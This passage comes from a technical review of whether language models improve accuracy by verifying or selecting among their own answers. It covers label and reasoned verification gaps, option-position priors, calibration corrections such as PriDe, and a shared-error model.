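With a spread of 0.2, eight of the sixteen negative label results are more than two standard errors below zero. They come from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, 14B and 32B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-3.1 8B. With a spread of 0.4, five results from four models are still more than two standard errors below zero. If every true gap were zero, about two results in 84 would fall that low by chance, but none would be expected near −5.61 or −6.59.

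Another table in the paper gives a partial check, because it repeats the label gaps for the top 20% with slightly different values. The 14B model's gap is −6.09 there instead of −5.61, and the 32B model's is −2.30 instead of −1.98. No label gap changes by more than half a point, and none changes sign. The differences are unexplained, but they are a good reason to ignore the second decimal place.

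Song and colleagues used only one label prompt for GSM8K, and a different one might have changed some of these gaps by more than a standard error. The result for Qwen-1.5 14B is solid evidence about that model with that prompt and cutoff, but much weaker evidence about label verification in general.

They also chose the cutoffs in their tables by looking at the reported results. For each format, the tables use the cutoffs that worked best for most models. This makes the positive gaps look better than they would on new data, though probably only a little, since many models share the same few cutoffs. It is very unlikely to have caused the negative gaps.

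### Where the paper's text and tables part

Qwen-1.5 0.5B has a negative gap in six of the eight columns in Song and colleagues' table. They also name Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as models with a non-positive gap for nearly all verification methods, and conclude that small models cannot self-improve, but their table does not support the claim for these two models. Qwen-2 0.5B has a positive gap in seven of the eight columns, including three label gaps above three points. Llama-2 7B has no negative gap, and keeping its top 20% raises its accuracy from 11.6% to 13.8%.

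The conclusion fits better if we restrict it to reasoned verification, where neither of these two models gained as much as 0.75 points. Very small models may be unable to write a useful justification. But the table doesn't support attributing non-positive label gaps to small model size, since Qwen-1.5 14B and 32B had them, while the much smaller Qwen-1.5 1.8B gained about three points at both quantile cutoffs.

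The relative gaps for the label and reasoned formats also seem to be different quantities, so comparing them directly could be misleading. A relative gap is defined as an average of separate ratios, one for each question. But each model's relative label gaps are its ordinary label gaps multiplied by a constant, which is 1 / (1 − accuracy) for 17 of the 21 models. For Qwen-1.5 14B, −5.61 / (1 − 0.639) is about −15.5, and the table has −15.54. An average of separate ratios would not follow this rule so exactly. The reasoned gaps don't follow it. For the binary verdict of Qwen-1.5 7B, the rule would give 8.7, but the table has 14.06.

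The study also used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. It describes its two full gap tables as covering both benchmarks, but both tables are for GSM8K, so a reader can't check whether Qwen-1.5 14B also had negative label gaps on the harder MATH problems.

All the models in the tables are base models. Song and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama and got noisier results. In the two Qwen families they tried, the relative gap no longer rose steadily with model size. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so this limits how far the base-model results generalize.

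### Reasoned verdicts and tournaments

Reasoned verification was much more reliable. Across three versions of it and 21 models, only two of the 63 results were negative (−0.02 and −0.01, both from Qwen-1.5 0.5B).

The binary reasoned verdict was dependable, but label verification with the top 20% had a larger gap for 17 of the 21 models. The average gap was 3.6 points for label verification and 2.3 for the binary verdict. The comparison is a bit uneven, since the quantile cutoff always keeps a fifth of the answers while the binary verdict keeps however many the model accepts. Still, giving up label verification because of its result with Qwen-1.5 14B would have lowered accuracy for most of the other models.

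The gap stayed negative, at −5.73 points, when Song and colleagues added a reasoned filter to the label filter and kept only the Qwen-1.5 14B answers that passed both the label cutoff and the binary reasoned verdict. Combining two reasoned filters without the label score gave a gap of +2.45 points. The loss came with the label score, and any gain from the reasoned verdict was too small to offset it.

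Part of the difference between the formats may come from how the benchmark marks answers. After one round of training on filtered answers, Qwen-1.5 7B and 14B were more accurate than the filtered answers themselves. Song and colleagues attribute the extra gain to better adherence to the required answer format, which means the benchmark had been marking some solutions wrong for their format. Only the reasoned prompts mention the closing phrase a solution needs, so a label verifier might reasonably accept a solution that the benchmark rejects. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B model had the same formatting problem and one of the largest label gaps.

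Three of the 21 tournaments lowered accuracy, by 1.03 points for Qwen-1.5 32B, 0.44 for Qwen-1.5 1.8B and 0.40 for Llama-3.1 70B. Tournament results are noisier than the others because five rounds reduce 128 answers to only four winners per question. If half of a model's answers to each question are right, the accuracy of four randomly chosen answers has a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error over the benchmark is then about 0.7 points, and none of the three losses is large compared with that.

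### Choosing the best of four answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested list selection with 14 models, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The four tasks were GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and MT-Bench (open-ended instructions for which GPT-4 graded the responses). Each model sampled four answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, then chose one with randomness turned off.

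Jiang and colleagues report no significant gain in 54 of 56 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Llama-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, which gained 3.2 and 2.1 points. They did not run GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench, where the model would have been close to grading itself, so there are only 55 results. Of these, 28 are positive, 25 are negative and two are zero.

These 54 results do not demonstrate a non-positive gap. The test assumes that choosing is no better than picking at random, and rejects that assumption only if the gain is too large to be likely by chance. A smaller gain is consistent with that assumption, but also with a small real improvement. Llama-2 70B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K with a p-value of 0.12. This implies a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 5.9. That range includes the 4.91-point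 gap that Song and colleagues found for the same base model on the same benchmark with label verification. MT-Bench had only 160 items, so it was even less likely to reveal a small gain.

However, two significant gains are no more than chance would produce, because about three of 55 tests would be significant at the 5% level even if all the true gaps were zero. The results as a whole suggest that gaps in this format were small for most of these models, but they don't show whether a typical gap was slightly above or below zero.

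The p-values for TriviaQA are also hard to reconcile with the stated sample of 17,944 questions. Llama-2 13B gained 1.4 points, with a reported p-value of 0.07. With that many questions, the p-value should be about 0.03 at most, regardless of how the right and wrong answers overlap. Either the test used fewer questions or the calculation went wrong. Correcting this might make several of the small TriviaQA gains significant.

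Jiang and colleagues calculated p-values only for gains, so the significance of the losses has to be estimated separately. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, the standard error of the difference is at most about two points for these models if the model's choice and the random pick are independent, and smaller if they tend to agree. Llama-2 13B Chat fell from 28.3% to 22.8% and Llama-2 70B Chat from 42.5% to 36.6%, both losses of about three standard errors. The largest loss was on TriviaQA, where the Llama-2 7B base model fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. Without that result, the average change on TriviaQA would be +0.23 points instead of −0.99.

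### What invalid choices cost

Much of the 16.9-point drop may come from a formatting failure rather than from the model systematically choosing its own wrong answers. On 25.8% of the questions, Llama-2 7B did not reply with a valid number from 1 to 4, and Jiang and colleagues gave those replies the score of the worst answer on the list.

We can put a limit on the cost. Suppose that invalid replies were equally common on questions the model tends to get right and on questions it tends to get wrong. A random pick on the affected questions would then have been right 37.1% of the time. If every one of those lists contained a wrong answer, the penalty removed all of that accuracy, and the cost was

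0.258 × 37.1 ≈ 9.6 points

It was smaller if some lists contained four correct answers, because the worst answer in such a list is still correct. That leaves at least 7.3 points of the loss to explain. Even in this most favorable case, the valid choices were right only about 27% of the time, ten points less often than a random pick. But the invalid replies could account for the whole loss if they were concentrated on questions that the model usually answered correctly.

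Jiang and colleagues also had the model write out its chosen answer instead of giving the answer's number. Accuracy rose from 20.2% to 29.3%, even though invalid replies became slightly more common, at 28.0%. This suggests that answering by number was part of the problem. The loss was now 7.8 points. By the same calculation as before, invalid replies could account for up to 10.4 points, so they may explain the entire loss.

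Llama-2 13B Chat gave invalid replies on 13.1% of the GSM8K questions, which by the same arithmetic could explain up to 3.7 of the 5.5 points it lost. The remaining 1.8 points are roughly one standard error, which weakens the evidence for a real loss. No rate is reported for Llama-2 70B Chat, but Jiang and colleagues say the rate is often less than 5%. At 5%, invalid replies would explain only about two of the 5.9 points it lost, so this model is the study's best candidate for a real loss on mathematics.

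Scoring an invalid reply as the worst answer is defensible for a system that has to work without supervision, but it measures something different from a model's ability to recognize a good answer. A practical system could pick a random answer when the reply is invalid, which would remove the penalty entirely.

### Prompts, examples and easier wrong answers

Changing the prompt did not consistently remove the losses Jiang and colleagues found on GSM8K. Tripling the number of worked examples raised the gap for Llama-2 7B Chat from −2.8 to +0.1 points but lowered it for the 13B version from −5.5 to −6.8. With a more elaborate instruction to evaluate the options critically, the 13B model scored 21.9%, compared with 22.8% under the original wording. On TriviaQA, adding written reasoning to the examples changed the gaps of the three Llama-2 Chat models by at most 0.3 points.

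The 7B and 70B Chat models did worse than a random pick on GSM8K both when they chose from a list of four answers and when they scored each answer separately. Choosing from the list gave accuracies of 17.6% and 36.6%, and picking the answer with the highest score gave 17.5% and 37.9%. The difficulty of comparing four long answers at once therefore does not fully explain the low accuracy.

In the most informative experiment, Jiang and colleagues made the wrong answers easier to spot. For TriviaQA, they replaced each wrong candidate with the correct answer to some other question, so a question about a person might have a place as an option. For GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. The gap improved for every model tested on GSM8K, and on TriviaQA the models now chose much better than chance.

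The models could choose the right option when the alternatives were implausible, but they had difficulty telling a correct answer from their own errors. This rules out the simplest formatting explanation, that they could not do the selection task at all. It does not rule out a preference for certain option numbers, which could be too weak to change the choice when one option was obviously better but still decide close cases.

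Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which learned mainly by filling in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next word, did better. They gained 5.8 and 4.2 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 and 4.8 on TruthfulQA, but their gains on GSM8K were small. Jiang and colleagues cautiously suggest that next-word training may partly explain the other models' weak results. Their caution is warranted because there are only two Flan models, and these also differ from the others in their training data.

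### Results with newer models

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. Later studies are not direct replications because they changed the format, the verifier or the measure, partly in response to the 2024 result. Lu and colleagues had all 37 of their models reason before each verdict because Song and colleagues had found that format more stable.

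The most relevant newer results are on list selection. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) gave each of three Qwen3 models eight of its own solutions to a problem and had it reason about which was best. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The best possible score is the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the eight.

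| Model | Average solution | Model's choice | Majority vote | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4% | 48.8% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 90.0% |

None of the three models had a negative gap when choosing among its own answers on three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The two larger models made clear gains, and the 8B model achieved almost three quarters of the available improvement. The smallest model gained little. Its score on the 2025 problems went from 37.9% to 38.3%, which is no real change on a 30-problem test where each problem counts for 3.3 points.

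The majority votes make these gains harder to interpret. A model that sees eight solutions can choose the most common final answer without checking anything. Qwen3-4B did no better than a majority vote on any of the three mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-8B beat the vote on all three, so it was probably doing some checking as well. This shortcut isn't available in label verification, because the verifier sees one solution at a time.

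This may be one reason why Lu and colleagues found so little benefit for models of the same family. When Qwen3 models and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged their own solutions one at a time, verifier gain was minimal on average over nine tasks. Older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models gained more. Lu and colleagues suspect that the newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models' solutions, but in only 1–2% of the older models' solutions. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so the presence of a majority among the candidates is at most part of the explanation.

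Studies of one-word verdicts on newer models give mixed results. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) comes closest to Song and colleagues' format, with a verifier that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a proposed GSM8K answer is correct. It reports a mean AUROC of 0.463 for the probability of "Yes". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. But the verifier was a different model from the generator, and an AUROC computed over a whole benchmark mostly compares answers to different questions, so it could fall below 0.5 even if the gap were positive.

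A model in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) had a positive verifier gain when it checked its own answers. Its initial answers were correct 75.5% of the time. When checking them, it confirmed 98% of the correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Despite this strong bias towards "yes", about 81.6% of the answers it accepted were correct, a gain of about six points. The generation-verification gap could be smaller because these rates pool all questions.

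The differences between models have also persisted. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the probability of "True" with a score based on the answer's average likelihood on a multiple-choice science exam. The probability of "True" was the better estimate of correctness for Phi-2 and a distilled DeepSeek model, but results for two Qwen models were mixed or worse. These results measure calibration, which is how well a stated probability matches the actual rate of success, and a model can be well calibrated overall without correctly ranking its answers to any one question. These studies did not test whether a current model would still show a gap like the −5.61 of Qwen-1.5 14B.

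## How do option preferences and cutoffs distort the verdict?

A model may lean towards the word "Correct" before reading a solution, just as it may lean towards option A before reading the options. This preference, called an option prior, can make a filter useless. But a prior that is the same for every answer to a question cannot explain why some models lost accuracy when they kept their own highest-scoring answers. To lose accuracy this way, a model must prefer some answers to a question over others.

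### Evidence and prior in a label score

The difference between the logits of "Correct" and "Incorrect", which determines the label score s, is the log-odds of "Correct" and equals log(s / (1 − s)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a score of 0.5, 0.85 to a score of 0.7, and 1.39 to a score of 0.8. A simple model splits the log-odds into two parts:

log(s / (1 − s)) = e(x, y) + b(x)

Here e(x, y) is the evidence the verifier finds for answer y to question x, and b(x) is the option prior, which is positive if the verifier leans towards "Correct". The split is an assumption, since an experimenter observes only the sum.

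The prior b(x) adds the same amount to every answer to a question, so it doesn't change their order or which answers a quantile cutoff keeps. But a fixed cutoff τ keeps an answer when e(x, y) is at least log(τ / (1 − τ)) − b(x), so raising the prior by 1 has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by 1 on the log-odds scale.

Suppose a question has five answers, three of them correct, so accuracy before filtering is 60%. The table shows each answer's score and what it becomes if the prior rises by 1 or 2.

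| Answer | Original score | Prior + 1 | Prior + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correct | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Correct | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Wrong | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

With a fixed cutoff of 0.7, none of the original scores passes. Raising the prior by 1 lets four answers through, three of them correct, for an accuracy of 75% and a gap of +15 points. Raising it by 2 lets all five through, and the gap is zero. Raising it by 0.7 would let through only the three correct answers, for a gap of +40 points. A quantile cutoff that keeps the top three answers gives a gap of +40 points in every column, because the verifier always ranks the correct answers above the incorrect ones.

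A prior can also turn a fixed-cutoff gap negative, but only if the evidence is already misleading in some score range, because changing the prior moves the effective cutoff along the question's ROC curve without changing the curve. In the earlier example with three score bands, a prior against "Correct" could leave only the misleading top band above the cutoff.

A large prior also affects soft weights, w = exp(s/β), by pushing all the scores towards 1 and making the weights more equal. In the table, the difference between the best and worst scores shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07. Using the log-odds instead of s avoids this, because the prior then multiplies every weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

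### Preferences that change the ranking

A model might also prefer long solutions, tidy layouts or fluent prose. These features differ between answers to the same question, so the log-odds need a third term:

log(s / (1 − s)) = e(x, y) + b(x) + c · z(x, y)

The feature z could be the solution's length, for instance, and c is the strength of the preference. Suppose the two wrong answers in the table have a feature that adds 0.8 to their log-odds. Their scores rise from 0.50 and 0.45 to 0.69 and 0.65, above all three correct answers. The top three now contain two wrong answers and one correct one, so accuracy falls from 60% to 33%. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds of all five answers would have left the top three unchanged.

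The preference systematically favors wrong answers only if the feature tends to occur with them. Within a question, the covariance of the log-odds with correctness equals the covariance of the evidence with correctness plus c times the covariance of the feature with correctness. If right and wrong solutions are equally long on average, a preference for length mostly adds noise, which weakens the filter without reversing it. In mathematics, it is hard to guess whether longer solutions are more or less likely to be right, because a longer solution has more steps where an error can occur, but a shorter one may have skipped a necessary step.

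There is little evidence that such features caused the published losses. Song and colleagues warn that changes in output length can inflate the apparent benefit of fine-tuning, but they did not measure how length or layout affected the label score. Kadavath and colleagues adjusted for length in a related method, which judges an answer by the probability of its tokens. They averaged over the tokens instead of summing because harder programming problems need longer answers.

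### Where priors come from, and how to subtract them

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) identified three sources of option priors in GPT-3 when it classified text from a few examples. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in its pretraining data. The position effect could outweigh the frequency effect. After three positive film reviews followed by one negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Reversing the order of two examples in another prompt cut its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. On a balanced task with 14 topics, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

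The verification prompts in *Mind the Gap* included four examples before each verdict, so the mix and order of the example labels could have shifted the verifiers' priors in the same way. One of the two label words may also be more common than the other in pretraining text.

Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect was typically a simple shift in the language model's outputs, as the model with a constant b assumes. For one sentiment prompt, the outputs separated positive from negative examples well, but the usual cutoff of 0.5 was too low and produced many false positives. Raising the cutoff to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

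Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the prior by replacing the input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". The method then divides each label's probability by the probability that the label received for the empty input. With two labels, this amounts to a subtraction:

corrected log-odds = log(s / (1 − s)) − log(s₀ / (1 − s₀))

where s₀ is the score of the empty input. In their example, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive, so the correction would subtract 0.48 from the log-odds of every review. In the main experiments they averaged three empty inputs. With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised the smaller GPT-3's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The 175-billion-parameter version was already at 93.6% and improved only to 94.3%.

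These are large gains in classification, but contextual calibration cannot change a quantile gap, because it subtracts the same number from the score of every answer to a question and so leaves their ranking unchanged. It can help only when the cutoff is fixed, and even then it only shifts the scores. In the five-answer example, the verifier might have no prior and still score every answer below 0.7 because its evidence is weak. Calibration would then subtract zero and leave every score below the cutoff.

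Estimating the prior from empty inputs can also go wrong. *Calibrate Before Use* reports that many such inputs work, though some work much better than others. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that on a task that asks whether one text follows from another, replacing both texts with "N/A" biases the model towards saying yes, possibly because they match. Similarly, a verifier may have good reason to call "N/A" an incorrect solution, in which case a low score would reflect evidence rather than a prior.

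### P(True): good separation with a badly placed cutoff

Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern when a 52-billion-parameter model judged its own answers. Their prompt asked whether a proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". With a fixed prompt, P(True) clearly separated correct from incorrect answers, but its values did not match the actual success rates. On arithmetic, almost every answer scored above 0.5. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 would therefore keep nearly all of them and produce a gap near zero, however well P(True) ranked the answers.

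The six examples in the prompt do not obviously explain this lean towards "True". Three were labelled true and three false, and the last two were false, so biases towards frequent and recent labels would, if anything, have favoured "False".

Giving the model 20 examples from the task improved its calibration more than its ranking, as measured by an AUROC pooled over questions. The examples seem to have taught the model mostly where to place its scores.

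Temperature scaling has the same limitation. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, and Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by raising the temperature to 2.5. Dividing log-odds by 2.5 turns a score of 0.90 into 0.71, which would fail a fixed cutoff of 0.8, but it also leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Any correction that always maps a higher score to a higher score can greatly improve calibration without changing a quantile gap.

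### Selection bias in lists

In list selection, the option prior is a preference for a letter, number or position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured it in 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. For their simplest test, they used MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and moved every correct answer to the same position. The table shows six models' accuracy in percent.

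| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Vicuna 33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

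Llama 30B lost 27 points when the correct answers moved from A to D. Option preferences followed no common pattern, even among models of the same family. Adding worked examples could also change them, as when Llama 30B went from avoiding C to favouring it.

A preference for A could be a preference for the letter (token bias) or for the first position (position bias). Zheng and colleagues used two tests to separate them. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option. In the other, they removed the letters and asked for the text of the chosen option. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied with whether the correct answer was A, B, C or D. The table gives this variation as a standard deviation, in percentage points, for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science exam questions.

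| Prompt | Spread, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Spread, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in order | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |
| Numbers | 3.8 | 65.8 | 2.1 | 82.3 |
| Told to ignore order | 6.1 | 66.3 | 3.9 | 84.2 |
| Reasoning first | 4.5 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 84.5 |

Removing the letters eliminated most of the bias, while shuffling them did little, which suggests that the letters are the main cause. But two other models, Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, kept a pronounced bias without letters, and removing the letters slightly increased the bias of two Llama-2 models on MMLU and ARC. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo to treat the options fairly did not solve the problem, nor did having it write out its reasoning, so a verifier that reasons may still be influenced by the order of the options.

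*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* labeled the answers in its lists with numbers instead of letters. Llama-2 7B's accuracy rose when it wrote out its choice, which is equally consistent with a preference for certain numbers and with trouble connecting a number to the right answer.

A model's own answers may all be wrong, so such a list could naturally include "none of the above", but the option prior can steer the model away from choosing it. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with that phrase, their largest model was strongly biased against it, and even 20 examples did not help.

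### The PriDe correction

PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, assumes that the observed probability of a label is proportional to a prior for the label times a belief about the option beside it:

P_obs(label i) ∝ P_prior(label i) × P_content(option beside label i)

On a log scale this is the same sum of evidence and prior as before. To estimate the prior, the method rotates the options through the positions until each label has stood beside each option once. The average log-probability of a label then contains the same total contribution from the options, whichever label it is. Any remaining difference between labels must come from the prior:

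P_prior(label i) = softmax over labels of [ average over rotations of log P_obs(label i) ]

Dividing by the prior gives the corrected belief:

P_content(option i) ∝ P_obs(label i) / P_prior(label i)

Suppose a model choosing between two candidates gives label A a probability of 0.80 when A marks the first candidate and 0.55 when A marks the second. It chooses A both times, so it picks a different candidate in each order. The log-odds of A are 1.39 and 0.20, and their average of 0.79 corresponds to a prior of 0.69 for A. Subtracting that average from A's log-odds in each order gives the first candidate a probability of 0.64 both times.

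PriDe doesn't need the correct answers, and it saves computation by rotating the options for only a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and applying the average prior to the rest. The estimated priors also transferred reasonably well between subjects. PriDe mostly changed choices in which the model had little confidence, and the new choice was usually among the original top two, which suggests that the prior mainly decides close cases. The prior could matter more in self-verification, because a model's own answers to a question may be closer to one another than the options in an exam, but Zheng and colleagues tested only exams.

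### Why a random order protects the average

An option prior makes a model use less of what it knows about the answers, but when the order is random it cannot by itself make the choice worse than a random pick. If a model always chose the first of its own answers without reading them, its accuracy would equal the average accuracy of the list.

Consider lists of two with one right and one wrong answer. Let d be the log-odds by which the model favours the content of the right answer, negative if it favours the wrong one, and let b ≥ 0 be its prior for the first position. If d lies between −b and b, the model picks the first answer whatever it is, and is right half the time. Only a preference stronger than b affects the average, so, ignoring ties,

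gap on these lists = ½ · [P(d > b) − P(d < −b)]

As b grows, both probabilities fall and the gap approaches zero. If the model never favours the content of a wrong answer, the second probability is zero and the gap cannot be negative for any b. Lists in which both answers are right or both are wrong contribute nothing.

A position prior can turn a positive gap negative only if the model's preferences for wrong answers tend to be stronger than its preferences for right ones. Suppose the model favours the right answer by 0.5 in 70% of the mixed lists and the wrong one by 1.5 in the other 30%. Without a prior, it chooses correctly 70% of the time, for a gap of +20 points. With a prior of 1, position overrides the weak preferences, so half of those choices are right, and the model still chooses wrongly in the other 30% of lists. Accuracy falls to 35% and the gap to −15 points. With a prior of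 2, position determines every choice and the gap is zero.

The other way the gap can become negative is if the order of the candidates correlates with their correctness. If an earlier step sorts the candidates so that correct ones tend to come last, a verifier's preference for the first option systematically lowers its accuracy. Independent samples listed in the order the model drew them have no such correlation.

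The answer-moving test supports this account. For each of the six models, average accuracy over the four placements is within about one point of its accuracy in the original order, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Every model scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, even with the worst placement. However, the distractors were other people's wrong answers, which a model may choose less often than its own.

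Tournaments work the same way. Song and colleagues found that their verifiers preferred the first of two answers with an average probability of 0.56, and concluded that there was no critical recency bias. Recency bias would favour the later answer, but this preference is for the earlier one. The standard deviation across models and rounds was 0.12, so the preference could be much stronger in some cases. With randomly paired answers, though, such preferences would mostly shrink the gap.

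### Newer models, and verdicts read from the wrong token

Selection bias persists. In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two models on arithmetic questions with seven options. When the correct answer was placed at random, Gemma-3-12B scored 65.0% and Qwen2.5-14B scored 74.2%. When it was always A, the scores rose to 85.4% and 92.9%. Applying PriDe to the randomly placed questions raised Qwen's accuracy to 79.0% but left Gemma's almost unchanged at 64.4%, so removing a strong prior does not guarantee a large benefit.

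Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 899 questions from exams for Chilean teachers. Some, but not all, of the models did worse when the correct answer was D. As in the older test, averaging over the four placements gave almost the same accuracy as the original order. Both studies used exam questions, so although they show that newer models can have option priors, they don't measure how strong these priors are when a model judges its own answers.

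Another problem with label scores from instruction-tuned models is that the first token may not contain the verdict. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the letter the model chose in its written answer. The two disagreed on 10.2% of MMLU questions for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 51.4% for Llama-2 7B Chat and 56.8% for Gemma-7B-Instruct. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", and its accuracy was 30.2% by first token but 50.8% by written answer. Reading the probabilities at a later token helped slightly but did not eliminate the difference.

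For the two models whose first-token and written answers differed on more than half of the questions, the written answers also had less selection bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Some apparent option priors may therefore come from reading probabilities at a point where the model was not about to give an answer. The label score can have the same error, though probably less so with base models, for which a short label is a natural continuation of the prompt.

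### Familiarity with the format

A model may also have too little practice giving verdicts to express what it knows. In discussing their unstable label results, Song and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, as evidence that multiple-choice evaluation can be unreliable, especially for small models. As its title indicates, the paper is about how training on a type of task affects test results.

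*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a model can spend much of its training able to state a fact but not to verify it reliably. It tracked when facts became available in different kinds of task during training. Completing a sentence became reliable after about 70,000 training steps, answering an open question after 85,000 and choosing from options after 99,000. Picking the option that is *not* true took 868,000 steps, and verification emerged only in a later stage of pretraining.

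In the log-odds, unfamiliarity makes the evidence e(x, y) small or noisy, so the prior and accidents of wording dominate the score. The gap should then be near zero. Unfamiliarity would make the gap clearly negative only if the accidents of wording favoured wrong answers. Familiarity is also not a fixed property of a model, since *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that some tasks suit lettered options and others suit scoring the text of each option.

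### Two opposite patterns in the gap tables

The label gaps on school mathematics show two patterns that the log-odds model treats very differently. The analysis below is inference, because Song and colleagues published the gaps but not the scores of individual answers.

In the first pattern, quantile cutoffs help but fixed cutoffs do not. Qwen-1.5 1.8B gained 3.06 and 2.70 points with cutoffs at the top 30% and top 20%, but its gaps at fixed cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.8 were −0.01 and 0.00. Llama-2 13B gained 3.45 and 3.18 points with the quantile cutoffs, but its gaps at the fixed cutoffs were −0.13 and +0.01. These models resemble the first column of the five-answer example, in which the ranking is informative but hardly any score reaches 0.7. Either a prior against "Correct" or weak evidence that leaves every score near 0.5 would produce this result.

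Llama-3.1 8B fits less well, because it lost 2.25 points at the 0.7 cutoff. A prior may have left very few answers above the cutoff, which would make the measurement noisier. If one answer passed on each question and half of these were correct, the standard error over 1,320 questions would be about 1.4 points, and the loss would be only 1.6 standard errors. Qwen-2 0.5B's loss at the 0.8 cutoff is too large to be explained by this noise.

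Qwen-1.5 14B has the opposite pattern, with losses at both quantile cutoffs and a gain at the fixed cutoff of 0.7. A prior that is constant within a question cannot explain the losses. But a prior towards "Correct" could explain the gain by making the fixed cutoff lenient, so that the filter discarded only the lowest-scoring answers, most of them wrong. If so, the prior masked the faulty ranking at that cutoff but did not cause it.

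Two experiments could test this reading. The first would reword or reorder the labels. If the prior simply shifts the scores, this should change the fixed-cutoff gaps and leave the quantile gaps almost unchanged. The second would compare right and wrong answers to the same question, matched for length and layout. If Qwen-1.5 14B still scored the wrong answers higher, the cause would be its judgment of the mathematics rather than a preference for some kinds of text.

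## Why does a model accept its own mistakes?

When a model checks its own answer, it relies on the same knowledge that produced the answer. In the egg problem, a model that treats the 5 dropped eggs as extra eggs gets 41 instead of 31. If it misreads the question the same way while checking, it will mark 41 as correct and reject 31. A shared error like this can make the gap negative by raising the scores of particular wrong answers above that of the correct one.

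### A simple model of shared error

Suppose the verifier ignores the proposed answer, solves the question again, and accepts the proposal only if the two answers match. Let p_a be the share of the generator's attempts that end in answer a, and p_c the share that end in the correct answer. In self-verification the second attempt comes from the same model, so the verifier accepts answer a with probability p_a. Filtering multiplies each answer's share by this probability, and accuracy changes from p_c to

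p_c² / Σ_a p_a²

This is higher than p_c only if p_c > Σ_a p_a², where the sum is the chance that two independent attempts give the same answer. The table shows the calculation for four cases.

| Case | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Σ p_a² | Accuracy after filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular correct answer | 60% | 30%, 10% | 0.46 | 78% | +18 points |
| Popular wrong answer | 30% | 60%, 10% | 0.46 | 20% | −10 points |
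| Scattered wrong answers | 30% | seven with 10% each | 0.16 | 56% | +26 points |
| Two close rivals | 40% | 45%, and fifteen with 1% each | 0.36 | 44% | +4 points |

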